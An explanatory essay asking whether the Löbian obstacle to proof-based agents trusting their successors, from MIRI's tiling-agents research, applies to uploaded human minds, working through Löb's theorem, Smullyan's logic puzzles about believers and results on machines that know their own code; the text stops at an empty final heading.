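# Does the Löbian obstacle to trusting smarter successors apply to uploaded human minds?

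## What is the Löbian obstacle, and what would it mean for an upload to face it?

The Löbian obstacle is a limit on what an agent that acts only on formal proof can prove about its successors, meaning any later agents that it builds or turns itself into. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that has the same goal and also acts only on proofs. If both use the same proof system, the agent cannot prove that whatever the successor does will serve the goal. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky released in draft with the forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studied how a self-improving AI could keep its goals.

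An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a person's mind running as software copied from their brain. As of October 2026, no one has uploaded a human being. An upload would presumably think as people do, using fallible judgement that it can revise, and few people have ever acted on a formal proof. But it could also copy itself and read and edit its own code, which until now only programs could do. So it is not obvious whether a theorem about proof-based agents applies to uploads.

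### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in the system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A computer can therefore check a proof without understanding what it means. Peano arithmetic is the standard system for the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger and suffices for nearly all of mathematics. Below, T stands for any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic.

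A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a system that is still consistent but not sound, because it proves that false axiom.

Statements about proofs can be written as statements of arithmetic. A proof is a string of symbols, and strings can be coded as numbers, so "the number m codes a proof of φ" is an arithmetical claim that T can prove or refute by calculation, just like "7 divides 91". Logicians write □φ for "some number codes a proof of φ in T", or "φ is provable" for short.

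People who use T generally believe that it is sound. To prove this in T, they would have to prove □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ) for every statement φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic argument in mathematics, describes this as a failure of trust, since a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it has already settled it. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent", so a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* summarizes the problem by saying that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

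The proof of Löb's theorem resembles a joke argument that Santa Claus exists, which the Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, uses to introduce it. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that X is true. Then both the conditional and its first half hold, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the supposition. But the conclusion is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

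The joke as it stands cannot be expressed in T, because no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. But T can define provability, and Löb's argument replaces "true" in the joke with "provable". Take any φ for which T proves □φ → φ.

1. There is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or in words, "if L is provable, then φ". A standard construction called the diagonal lemma supplies such sentences.
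2. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ. It also proves □L, since it can check the proof of L. Putting these together, T proves φ.
3. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning of step 2 for itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, and therefore proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L, hence it proves □L, and with step 4 it proves φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions the argument needs besides the self-referential sentence. If T proves φ, it proves □φ (the rule of necessitation). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half (axiom K). And if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable (axiom 4). If □ means "the agent believes" instead of "T proves", the same five steps work for any agent whose beliefs meet these conditions and can include sentences like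 L.

The theorem still allows one kind of trust. For any particular number m, Peano arithmetic proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ", which *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls explicit reflection. If m does code a proof of φ, arithmetic proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it does not, arithmetic can verify that the first half is false, which also proves the conditional. But arithmetic has no single theorem that covers every m at once. An agent that reasons in arithmetic can therefore accept φ when it is given a proof, but not when it is only assured that one exists.

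### The toy case

In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked on the problem with MIRI, described the simplest example. An AI is programmed to take an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. It will not give itself bad goals, because it will find no proof that doing so turns out well. But it also gets stuck trying to justify harmless changes that leave its goals alone, even though one would expect it to accept them because the new version will also act only on proofs of good outcomes.

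In symbols, let G be the goal and let b stand for any action. The agent does b only if T proves b → G, that is, "if b happens, the goal is achieved". It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove:

- for every b, if the successor does b, then □(b → G).

To approve the successor it needs something slightly different:

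- for every b, if the successor does b, then b → G.

The gap between the two lines is □(b → G) → (b → G), or "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal". This is the soundness of T, restricted to statements about actions and the goal. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this for every b, it would also prove b → G for every b. Suppose the goal is to keep a greenhouse above freezing until spring. T would then prove that heating the greenhouse achieves this, and that smashing all the glass in January does too. An agent relying on T's proofs would have no reason to prefer one action to another. If T is sound, it does not prove that smashing the glass keeps the greenhouse warm. It therefore does not prove the bridging statement for every b, and the agent cannot approve its successor by this route.

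The argument applies even if the successor is not new or improved. An exact copy of the agent fails the test, and so does the agent itself a minute later, if it has to justify leaving its own code unchanged. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, traces the problem to how much the first agent must affirm. It must vouch in advance for every judgement the second agent might ever make, rather than just accept that a particular action has met the standard, and it cannot vouch in that way even for the reasoning it used before the modification.

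The toy case has a single goal that an action either achieves or does not, and this simplicity might be causing the problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked through a richer version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent is uncertain about its environment and judges actions by expected utility, the average value of an action over the ways things might go. It has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes alternatives. Each proposal comes with a proof in T that the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

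The two researchers first argued, in ordinary mathematical English, that this design never does worse than its fallback, because the agent either falls back or acts on a theorem of T, and the theorems of T are true. They then asked whether the agent could use the same argument to approve a successor with the same design. It could if T proved that such theorems are true. But by Löb's theorem, T would then also prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. So uncertainty about the environment does not help if the agent's confidence in its successor has to come from a proof.

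The human designers could complete an argument that their agent could not, because they believed that T was sound and said so in a language outside T. An upload would be in an odd position, since it would be both a human with opinions about which forms of reasoning are sound and software deciding whether to run a modified version of itself.

The designers cannot simply give the agent their belief as an extra axiom. One can write a system T* that contains ZFC and the axioms "whatever T* proves is true", but T* then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares also give an example of the failure that requires no logic to follow. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button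 or have a sound argument that the button will be pressed later still. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later self reasons identically, so no one ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and observe that the argument requires only enough trust in the reasoning of successors, however the agent works otherwise. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle keeps it from justifying waiting, so it has to press the button instead of putting the task off forever. This is a reason not to treat the obstacle as a mere nuisance for an upload, because a mind without it might trust its future self too freely.

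### Successors with weaker systems

An agent that cannot prove its own system sound can still prove a weaker one sound. Fallenstein and Soares set out the simplest scheme of this kind, which goes back to the 2013 paper. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Each system can prove the soundness of those below it, but not its own. An agent that reasons in T₇ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₆, by the same argument that failed when both used T.

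The T₆ agent can approve a T₅ agent, which can approve a T₄ agent. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot use the argument again. It can still act, but it can no longer justify a successor by arguing that the successor acts on proofs. Starting higher only postpones this. An agent could start with a system that justifies trust in every Tₙ in the infinite series, but its successor must use some particular Tₙ, say T₁₀₀₀, and each later successor must use a lower one. Longer infinite hierarchies have the same defect, because any strictly descending path through them reaches the bottom in finitely many steps.

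With each step down, the agent can also prove less mathematics. Goodstein sequences are an example if the bottom system is Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written that way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting one gives the next term, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting one gives the term after that, and so on. The sequence starting from 4 runs 4, 26, 41, 60, and climbs for an astronomically long time before it comes down. Every such sequence eventually reaches zero. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any one starting number but not for all of them together. The system one step up can prove the general statement, because it can confirm that what Peano arithmetic proves is true. A parent using that higher system might adopt a plan that relies on the general statement, and the successor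 it can approve could not verify the plan.

An agent can still approve a successor that is smarter in the sense of finding proofs more quickly and ingeniously, as long as the successor uses a weaker formal system. Löb's theorem concerns only the other sense of "smarter", the strength of the formal system, which determines what an agent could prove given unlimited time. Speed and ingenuity determine what it proves in practice. A faster successor that uses the parent's own system T therefore still faces the obstacle. But a parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆ and finds in an afternoon proofs the parent would not find in a thousand years, even if the parent has no idea how the successor finds them. A chain of increasingly brilliant agents is therefore possible, with each using a weaker system than the last, until the systems run out.

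The 2013 paper and later work describe technical ways to let such chains continue indefinitely, but present them as partial solutions.

### Why an agent would need general trust at all

An agent reasoning in arithmetic can endorse any particular proof, so the problem becomes manageable if the successor only finds proofs and the parent checks each one before anyone acts. Weaver considers an arrangement of this sort, in which the successor is a theorem-proving assistant that may think but not act. But the parent then has to approve everything, which poorly suits an agent that wants to become its successor rather than employ it.

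A parent might instead try to predict what its successor will do in each situation and check those actions one by one. This may be feasible if the successor is no smarter than the parent, but it is self-defeating if the successor is smarter. The reason is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, states that a self-improving agent has to reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Similarly, someone who could foresee every move of a stronger chess player would play just as well as that player. A weaker player can still have a well-founded belief, based on general facts about the stronger player, that the stronger one will probably win.

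In the proof-based models, the principle restricts the form of the parent's argument. The parent may prove things about "every action that the successor might take", for instance that the successor's motors move only after its checker has accepted a valid proof, but it may not rely on having computed which action the successor will choose. The argument in the toy case had this form, and the obstacle arises for such arguments. According to MIRI, the usual model of rational choice, in which an agent picks whatever maximises expected utility, does not reflect the principle at all. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

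Yudkowsky's second reason for working with proof was that an agent that improves itself may go through a very long series of rewrites. If it approves each rewrite by statistical testing, each one carries an independent chance of disaster, and those chances accumulate. A proof from true axioms adds no such chance at each step, at least within the predictable world of a computer chip. In his post on the paper (*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*), Yudkowsky conceded that its content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it with an analogy to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power isn't enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, but anyone who can't explain even how to do that is confused about the game.

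The "tiling" in the title is a property that such a design should have. An agent design tiles if its agents do not want to replace it, so that it repeats from each agent to its successor like a pattern on a floor. According to LessWrong's short reference entry *Tiling Agents*, the underlying question is how the original agent can trust that the agents it gives rise to will keep goals similar to its own.

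### An upload's situation

Under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter remarked that the Löb problem has little bearing on humans, since people cannot, or at least do not yet, modify themselves to such a degree. Another replied that any agent that takes in information about the world is modifying itself all the time. They were using the term in different senses. Self-modification here means deliberately editing the mechanisms by which one thinks or wants, so learning and changes of habit do not count. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Fallenstein for MIRI, gave an example from his own life. Moving from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed a great deal about how he handled evidence, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's reward system kept using the same learning algorithm throughout. An upload with the right tools could change that algorithm, so the first commenter's reason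 for setting humans aside would not apply to uploads.

Suppose an upload is thinking of running a copy of herself at a hundred times her present speed for a year and letting it manage her affairs. The copy will have a century to think. She cannot foresee its decisions, so the Vingean principle applies to her as it would to any AI. She can say that the copy will do only what it has concluded is right, by standards of reasoning she shares, and she would like to infer that what it does will be right. If the Löbian obstacle applied to her as it does to the agent in the toy case, she could not make this inference without becoming committed to the rightness of every possible plan. The obstacle would not depend on the copy's speed, so she would be equally unable to approve a copy running at her own speed, or herself tomorrow morning.

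People easily trust the person they will be tomorrow, so some part of the theorem presumably does not carry over to them. This does not show which part, or whether their trust is justified. It helps to separate three questions.

1. **Does the theorem apply to such a mind?** Löb's theorem is about formal systems that meet definite conditions, and a human being is an informal reasoner, whose beliefs come from fallible and revisable judgement. That may be enough to put an upload beyond its reach. Yet the conditions are few, and nothing in them mentions axioms or proof-checkers. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy them and become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences, and most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of those logics. Whether actual human belief satisfies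 them is another matter. An upload that knows its own code might also come closer to satisfying them than a person who does not.

2. **Does something like the obstacle survive in reasoning that is not proof?** An agent could escape the letter of Löb's theorem and still meet a relative of it. Fallenstein thought this likely, because the theorem belongs to a family of self-reference arguments and similar ones defeat simple-minded probabilistic schemes. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* points the other way: for a reasoner whose estimates are heuristic and open to revision, Löb's theorem and similar obstructions do not seem to apply.

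3. **Is informal trust reliable enough for a long series of self-modifications?** An upload might be perfectly able to trust its successors and be wrong to do so. In the same interview Muehlhauser imagined a John Doe who feels that, with enough time and computing power, he could modify himself again and again and keep his original goals. Fallenstein's reply was that John is probably just mistaken, and that if a human did succeed it would be by proving theorems and having a computer check them. This is a claim about error rates. It could hold even if Löb's theorem had no application to human minds whatever, and an upload that never met the obstacle could still lose its values, one plausible edit at a time.

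## Which of the theorem's assumptions does a human mind fail to meet?

Löb proved his theorem about formal systems, and the logician Raymond Smullyan showed that it also holds for believers. In a 1986 conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves*, and at greater length in *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, he replaced "the system proves p" with "the reasoner believes p", and the same proofs worked. His version is the one to test against a human being, because it states the conditions a believer must meet for the theorem to apply.

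Smullyan writes Bp for "the reasoner believes p", where a belief counts if the reasoner holds it at any time, past, present or future. His reasoner meets five conditions:

1. Logic: he believes every tautology, meaning every statement that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
2. Closure: if he believes p and believes "if p, then q", he believes q.
3. Introspection: if he believes p, he believes that he believes p.
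4. Self-knowledge: he believes that closure and introspection hold of him. For instance, he believes "if I ever believe p, I will believe that I believe it".
5. Self-reference: for any statement q, there is some statement k that he believes to be true exactly if Bk → q, or in words, "if I ever believe k, then q".

Introspection and self-knowledge correspond to the rule of necessitation and to axioms K and 4 in the proof for formal systems. Together with logic and closure, they let the reasoner prove about himself anything that an outsider can prove by elementary logic about all such reasoners.

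### Löb's theorem for believers

Smullyan's puzzles take place on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones, so a native is a knight exactly if what he says is true. A reasoner with rheumatism is thinking of trying the island's sulphur baths. His doctor, whom he trusts completely, tells him that the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will. Let C mean "the cure will work" and BC mean "the reasoner believes C". The reasoner now believes BC → C. This doesn't help him much, because he has no evidence that he will ever believe C.

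A native of the island tells the reasoner, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." Let k be "this native is a knight", Bk be "the reasoner believes k", and C be "the cure will work". Because he accepts the island's rules, the reasoner believes that k is true exactly if Bk → C is true. He then reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I ever believe k. Then I will believe what the native said, which is Bk → C.
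2. I will also believe Bk, because I always know what I believe.
3. From those two beliefs I will infer C. So if I ever believe k, I will believe C.
4. According to my doctor, if I believe C, then C is true. So Bk → C.
5. But this is exactly what the native said. So he is a knight, and k is true.
6. Now I believe k, so Bk is true. Together with step 4, this gives C.

The reasoner ends up sure that the cure will work, although he has been told nothing about the baths except what would follow if he believed in them. The same argument applies to any proposition p, so a reasoner who meets the five conditions and believes "if I believe p, then p" will come to believe p. Smullyan calls such a reasoner modest, because he vouches for his own judgement on a question only when he has already answered it. A reasoner who vouched for his judgement on every question would end up believing every proposition.

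If an upload and her faster copy had the same beliefs, and those beliefs met Smullyan's conditions, she could trust the copy's verdict on a plan in advance only if she already accepted the plan.

As with formal systems, taking p to be "0 = 1" gives the corollary about consistency: a modest reasoner who believes he is consistent believes that 0 = 1. Smullyan also gives an example in which a reasoner's confidence in his own consistency makes him inconsistent. A native says, "You will never believe that I'm a knight", to a reasoner who is certain that he will never contradict himself. The reasoner argues that if he ever believed the native was a knight, he would believe the native's statement that he does not believe it. By introspection, he would also believe that he does believe it, which would be a contradiction. Since he is certain he will never contradict himself, he concludes that he will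 never believe the native is a knight. That is what the native said, so he concludes that the native is a knight. But he now knows that he believes this, so he also concludes that the native's statement was false and the native is not a knight.

A reasoner who believes he is inconsistent also becomes inconsistent if he is stable, meaning that whenever he believes that he believes something, he does believe it. He would believe that he believes 0 = 1, and so he would believe 0 = 1. *Forever Undecided* concludes that a consistent and stable reasoner of this kind can never decide whether he is consistent.

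### Which failures matter

No human believes every tautology, because there are infinitely many. Smullyan admits that the assumption implies "something like immortality". An upload might live for a very long time, but on finite hardware she would still never get to most tautologies. Limited inference makes the general theorem false of people, because for most statements p no one will ever go through the argument. But someone can still go through it for the one statement she cares about. The argument about the cure has only six steps, and a patient reader can follow all of them.

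The requirement that the reasoner know his own closure is harder to meet. In the first three steps he predicts with certainty which conclusions he will draw. An honest person can't do this, because she may remember failing to draw an obvious conclusion, such as when she knew that it was Monday and that the bakery closes on Mondays, but walked there anyway. For her, "If I believed the native, I would draw the conclusion" is at most very likely, so the derivation fails as it stands. She can repair most of it by narrowing what B means, for example to "what I would accept after spending an afternoon on exactly this argument", because a careful person with a whole afternoon for six steps will nearly always draw the inferences. So this failure makes the result less certain but doesn't remove it. What happens to the argument when "will" turns into "almost certainly will" is a question for theories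 of probabilistic reasoning.

Forgetting has a similar effect. A forgotten belief still counts as a belief in Smullyan's sense, because B covers the reasoner's whole life. But someone who believes p at twenty and "if p, then q" at sixty may never have both in mind at once, and so never infer q. In some later puzzles, where the order of beliefs matters, Smullyan imagines a reasoner who keeps track of what he did and did not believe on every past day. Given logic and closure, such a record is practically enough to guarantee introspection as well. People's records of their beliefs are incomplete, but an upload could keep a complete, searchable log of her mental states, so she might overcome this weakness.

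Introspection also fails in people, who can act on an assumption for years without noticing that they hold it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes a logic of belief that drops the introspection axiom, "if I believe p, I believe that I believe p", and requires only that an agent who believes p should regard it as possible that it knows p. Löb's theorem for belief cannot be derived in this logic. The paper argues that the weaker condition also describes people better, since a sensible agent does not assume that all its beliefs amount to knowledge.

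But an upload should not rely much on this, because when she asks whether to trust her copy, she is thinking about beliefs she has put into words, and people do notice those. Smullyan also shows that trouble remains without introspection. Suppose a reasoner has only logic and closure, and believes that he is never wrong. A native tells him, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." He reasons that if he did believe it, he would be right, so the native's statement would be true and he would not believe it. Therefore he doesn't believe it. That makes the native's statement true, so the native is a knight. The reasoner now believes that the native is a knight and also believes that he does not believe this. The second belief is false, although he has not contradicted himself, and he reached it by assuming that he is never wrong.

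The repair works for belief, but a variant of this argument defeats the way the proposed logic handles knowledge. In that logic, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent knows everything that the logic proves. Let S be the sentence "I do not know S". If I knew S, it would be true, so I would not know it. So I don't know S, which means that S is true. Since this is a proof, I know S, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use the axiom that the paper dropped. Keeping sentences like S out of the language could block it, but the paper says that a logic for human-like agents has to include them.

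People meet the condition of self-reference if it requires only that they understand sentences such as "You will never believe that I'm a knight", and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* counts it as met for that reason. But the derivation also requires the reasoner to believe that the native who says this is a knight if and only if his statement is true. Smullyan points out that a visitor can decline to believe this, and the visitor's wisest course is to doubt the rules of the island. Similarly, a student whose theology professor tells him "God exists if and only if you will never believe that God exists" can keep his faith in his own consistency by not believing the professor. Being able to refuse such an equivalence blocks the derivation for people as they are now, whereas a formal system that includes arithmetic proves the corresponding equivalence and so cannot reject it.

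One route to the corollary needs no self-referring sentence. Suppose a reasoner with logic, closure and introspection believes that he would become inconsistent if he believed in his own consistency. Smullyan proves that this belief is correct. If the reasoner came to believe in his consistency, he would know that he believed it, would infer that he was inconsistent, and would then believe both that he was consistent and that he was not. So if a perfectly logical upload read about Löb's theorem and concluded that it applied to her, that belief would be enough to make her inconsistent if she also came to believe in her own consistency.

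People differ most clearly from Smullyan's reasoner in that they revise their beliefs. Smullyan says that someone who ran into a contradiction on the island would have rational grounds for doubting its rules, and he imagines that he and his readers would doubt them. To keep the problem interesting, he then stipulates that the reasoner goes on believing them. A real patient who reached step 6 would wonder how she had become so sure about baths she knew nothing about, and she would withdraw something, perhaps her complete faith in the doctor. The derivation is still valid for her, but it now serves as a reductio. It shows that she cannot keep all the premises and reject the conclusion, so she must choose what to give up.

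Revision also makes the theorem hard to state for people. Smullyan calls a reasoner consistent if everything he has believed, believes now or will believe forms a consistent set. A child who thinks that whales are fish and later learns that they are not is inconsistent by this definition, and if her beliefs were closed, she would believe every statement. If B stood only for what she believes at this moment, changing her mind would not make her inconsistent. But closure would fail, because drawing a conclusion takes time and she may change her mind about a premise before she finishes.

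Most people would not claim to be consistent. An author can stand by every sentence in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake, and authors often say so in their prefaces. A reasoner whose beliefs are closed under logical deduction could not hold these views together without contradicting himself. People can because they hold their beliefs with different degrees of confidence, and by "if I believe it, it's true" they mean that it is usually true. Smullyan proves that anyone who believes that at least one of his beliefs is false must be right, because if he were wrong, all his beliefs would be true, including that one.

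People who hold contradictory beliefs don't go on to infer everything from them. Someone may sincerely tell one friend that she is free on Thursday and another that she is travelling that day, and still reason sensibly about most other things. A closed reasoner with even one contradiction would believe everything. So both graded confidence and tolerance of contradiction block the theorem as stated. But the person can then say only that her copy's conclusions are usually right, while the agent in the toy case was trying to prove that they are always right.

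Acting without proof differs from the other failures because it doesn't affect the derivation. A reasoner who met all of Smullyan's conditions could still start up a copy of himself on a hunch. The proof-based agent with the greenhouse got stuck only because its programming forbade it to act on anything it had not proved, and people have no such rule. So the theorem may limit what an upload can consistently believe, but it does not by itself stop her from approving her copy.

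### "But an upload is a program"

All of this treats an upload as an ordinary person, but one might object that she runs on a computer. Given her starting state and a record of her inputs, the program determines everything she will ever do, so a second computer could list every sentence she will ever assert. A machine can also list the theorems of a formal system. On this view, she is a formal system however informal her thinking feels to her, and Löb's theorem applies after all.

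Once a mind has been uploaded as a definite program, "the upload will at some point assert p" becomes a statement of arithmetic, just as "some number codes a proof of p" is. The diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence k that arithmetic proves equivalent to "the upload will never assert k". The flesh-and-blood visitor could avoid such sentences by distrusting the native. An upload who accepts arithmetic can't avoid k that way, because the equivalence follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on a native's word. She would still have to know which program she is to recognise k as a sentence about herself.

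The objection also establishes a limit on what an upload can find out. In another puzzle in *Forever Undecided*, a man named Paul never believes anything false. He need not be logical, introspective or even present on the island. A native says, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." If Paul did believe it, the statement would be false, the native would be a knave and Paul would be mistaken. So Paul never believes it, which makes the statement true and the native a knight. Paul never believes the native is a knave either, since that would be false, so he remains undecided forever. The same argument, applied to the arithmetical sentence k, shows that an upload who never asserted anything false would leave at least one truth unasserted. This limit applies to every accurate program, including one that emulates a human brain. It is not the Löbian obstacle, because a mind can miss some truths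 and still have good reason to trust a copy of itself.

For the objection to produce the obstacle, the list of the upload's assertions would also have to be closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows logically from it. A list of someone's assertions need not be closed. It may contain "today is Monday" and "the bakery closes on Mondays" but not "the bakery is closed today". If the upload's life is finite, her list is finite too, so it can't contain every tautology, as a closed list would. A logician could add everything that follows from the list, and the result would be a formal system. If that system included enough arithmetic, Löb's theorem would apply to it. But it would not be a record of what the upload believes, because she would never have thought of most of its theorems and might reject some of them on sight.

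The extended system would also probably be inconsistent, because the list covers her whole life and so includes what she said both before and after she changed her mind. A single contradiction would let the system prove everything, so Löb's theorem would still hold for it, but we would learn nothing interesting about her from it. Leaving her inputs open would add more contradictions, because the same program would assert different things if given different news on the same morning, and a list covering every possible morning would include them all.

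In a formal system, whether something counts as a proof depends only on the proof, so a proof that passes the check today will always pass it. The code of a brain emulation doesn't fix what the uploaded person will accept in this way. The same code may be running when she takes up astrology and when she gives it up, because it can store her standards as data and update them.

One could instead count only the assertions she never takes back, which would be a better record of her settled judgement. But if she could go on thinking forever, there might be no machine that could list them. A machine can observe that she has asserted something, but it might have to watch her forever to confirm that she never retracts it. In a similar story by Smullyan, an immortal holds a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. If no bank will ever honour it, the cheque is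 bad, but she can never show this by trying banks, because there will always be more left to try.

The objection also confuses two kinds of formal theory about someone's beliefs, which Donald Perlis distinguished in *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988), a paper on how to represent knowledge and belief in logic. The theory's theorems can be the agent's own conclusions, or they can be someone else's conclusions about the agent. A formal description of an upload's code is a theory of the second kind. It may imply that the program will print "astrology works" at a certain step without implying that astrology works. An engineer who uses Peano arithmetic to prove things about the code cannot prove in that system that the system is sound. This would restrict the upload in the same way only if she adopted the system as her own standard for what to believe.

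### Why escaping the theorem is not enough

Some critics of MIRI's research drew a broader conclusion from facts like these. They argued that people predict their own future behaviour by extrapolating from experience with whatever rough methods they have, rather than by logical inference, and that an AI could do the same without running into Löb's theorem. The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes the related argument that a purely formal logic, which manipulates symbols without regard to their meaning, is on its own a poor model of how agents embedded in the world reason.

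People surely do manage without proof, and this is enough to show that Smullyan's theorem does not apply to them as it stands. Defenders of the research did not dispute this. They replied that no one has a formal account of the reasoning people use when they think "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that if this reasoning avoids the logical obstacles, it would be worth finding out how.

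More basically, escaping Löb's theorem does not by itself make a mind trustworthy. A coin escapes the theorem because it has no beliefs, and a person can escape it by having beliefs that are contradictory or too vague for anyone to state. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* considers dropping the requirement that an agent's beliefs be consistent, but rejects the idea. It argues that without the requirement, a logic of belief no longer sets a standard for correct reasoning and only describes the psychology of agents who sometimes contradict themselves.

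Smullyan makes a similar point about formal systems. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof is no evidence that the system is consistent. He compares relying on it to trusting a man because he claims that he always tells the truth. Likewise, an upload may be able to say "my copy will reason soundly" without running into a logical problem, but that is no evidence that the copy will. Whether she should believe it depends on how often her reasoning has been right before.

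## Can an upload that knows its own code believe that its reasoning is sound?

In a 2013 forum discussion of MIRI's work, one participant agreed that people who looked at their own source code would not notice a Löbian obstacle, because they do not know exactly when they will come to believe something. The participant did not see this as an advantage. Human mathematicians accept principles well beyond the usual axioms of set theory, but no one knows how they do it, or what would go wrong if someone edited their neural circuits. The obstacle appears in systems that are much weaker than mathematicians but can specify exactly what they will believe.

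A newly uploaded person would not understand her own code. Most of it would presumably be a huge table of connections between simulated neurons, and she could read it for years without learning what she believes. But the self-referential arguments require only that she can identify the program, not that she understands it. Given the file, a short script could write out a sentence of arithmetic equivalent to "this program will never assert this sentence", even if no one had ever read the file.

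A person with a biological brain may be sure that it works like some program, but she has no file to look at and no general way to find the right program by testing candidates. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) uses Rice's theorem to show that no mechanical method can decide, for every program, whether its output matches what a given mind can know. An upload wouldn't need such a method, because she could look up which file the computer was running.

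### What a machine can know about itself

Logicians took up this question in a dispute about whether minds are machines. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorems prove they are not, since a person can always recognise a truth that a given machine cannot prove. Shapiro (2006) points out in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that Paul Benacerraf, replying to Lucas in 1967, found a hidden assumption in the argument, that if I am a machine, I can know which one. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that I may be a machine that cannot identify its own program.

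Gödel had reached a similar view by 1951. He allowed that a single finite rule might produce all the mathematics that the human mind can prove (Koellner 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*). But he thought that we could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct. According to Horsten's *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (2005), Gödel was still asking in 1972 whether there was anything paradoxical about a machine with complete knowledge of its own program.

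The logician William Reinhardt had an answer by the mid-1980s: no machine can know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof. He imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows, in the language of arithmetic plus a symbol for "I know that". For the purposes of the proof the machine simply is this list, so nothing depends on whether it is conscious. He assumes five things:

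1. The machine knows every tautology.
2. If it knows "if p, then q" and knows p, it knows q.
3. It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
4. It knows that the first three conditions hold of it.
5. Everything it knows is true.

Suppose the machine also has two kinds of self-knowledge. It knows that it is truthful, so its list contains "if I know p, then p" for every p. It also knows its own code, so for some particular program e the list contains "I know p exactly if program e prints p" for every p. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that arithmetic proves equivalent to "program e never prints S". The machine can then reason as follows.

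1. I am program e, so e prints S exactly if I know S. Therefore S is true exactly if I don't know it.
2. Suppose S is false. Then I know S. But whatever I know is true, so S is true, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore S is true.
3. I derived this from arithmetic, from the fact that I am program e and from my own truthfulness. I know all of these, so I know S.
4. But then program e prints S, so S is false.

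The contradiction shows that no such machine exists. The argument uses the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness only at step 3, and only for the sentence S. If the machine is truthful but doesn't know it, an outsider can still go through the first two steps and conclude that S is true. The machine cannot reach this conclusion itself, even though S is about its own output.

Dropping introspection blocks Löb's theorem for belief, but it doesn't help here because the proof doesn't assume introspection. A machine that knows its own code gets introspection anyway, because it can run program e and see p in the output.

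### Giving up one kind of self-knowledge

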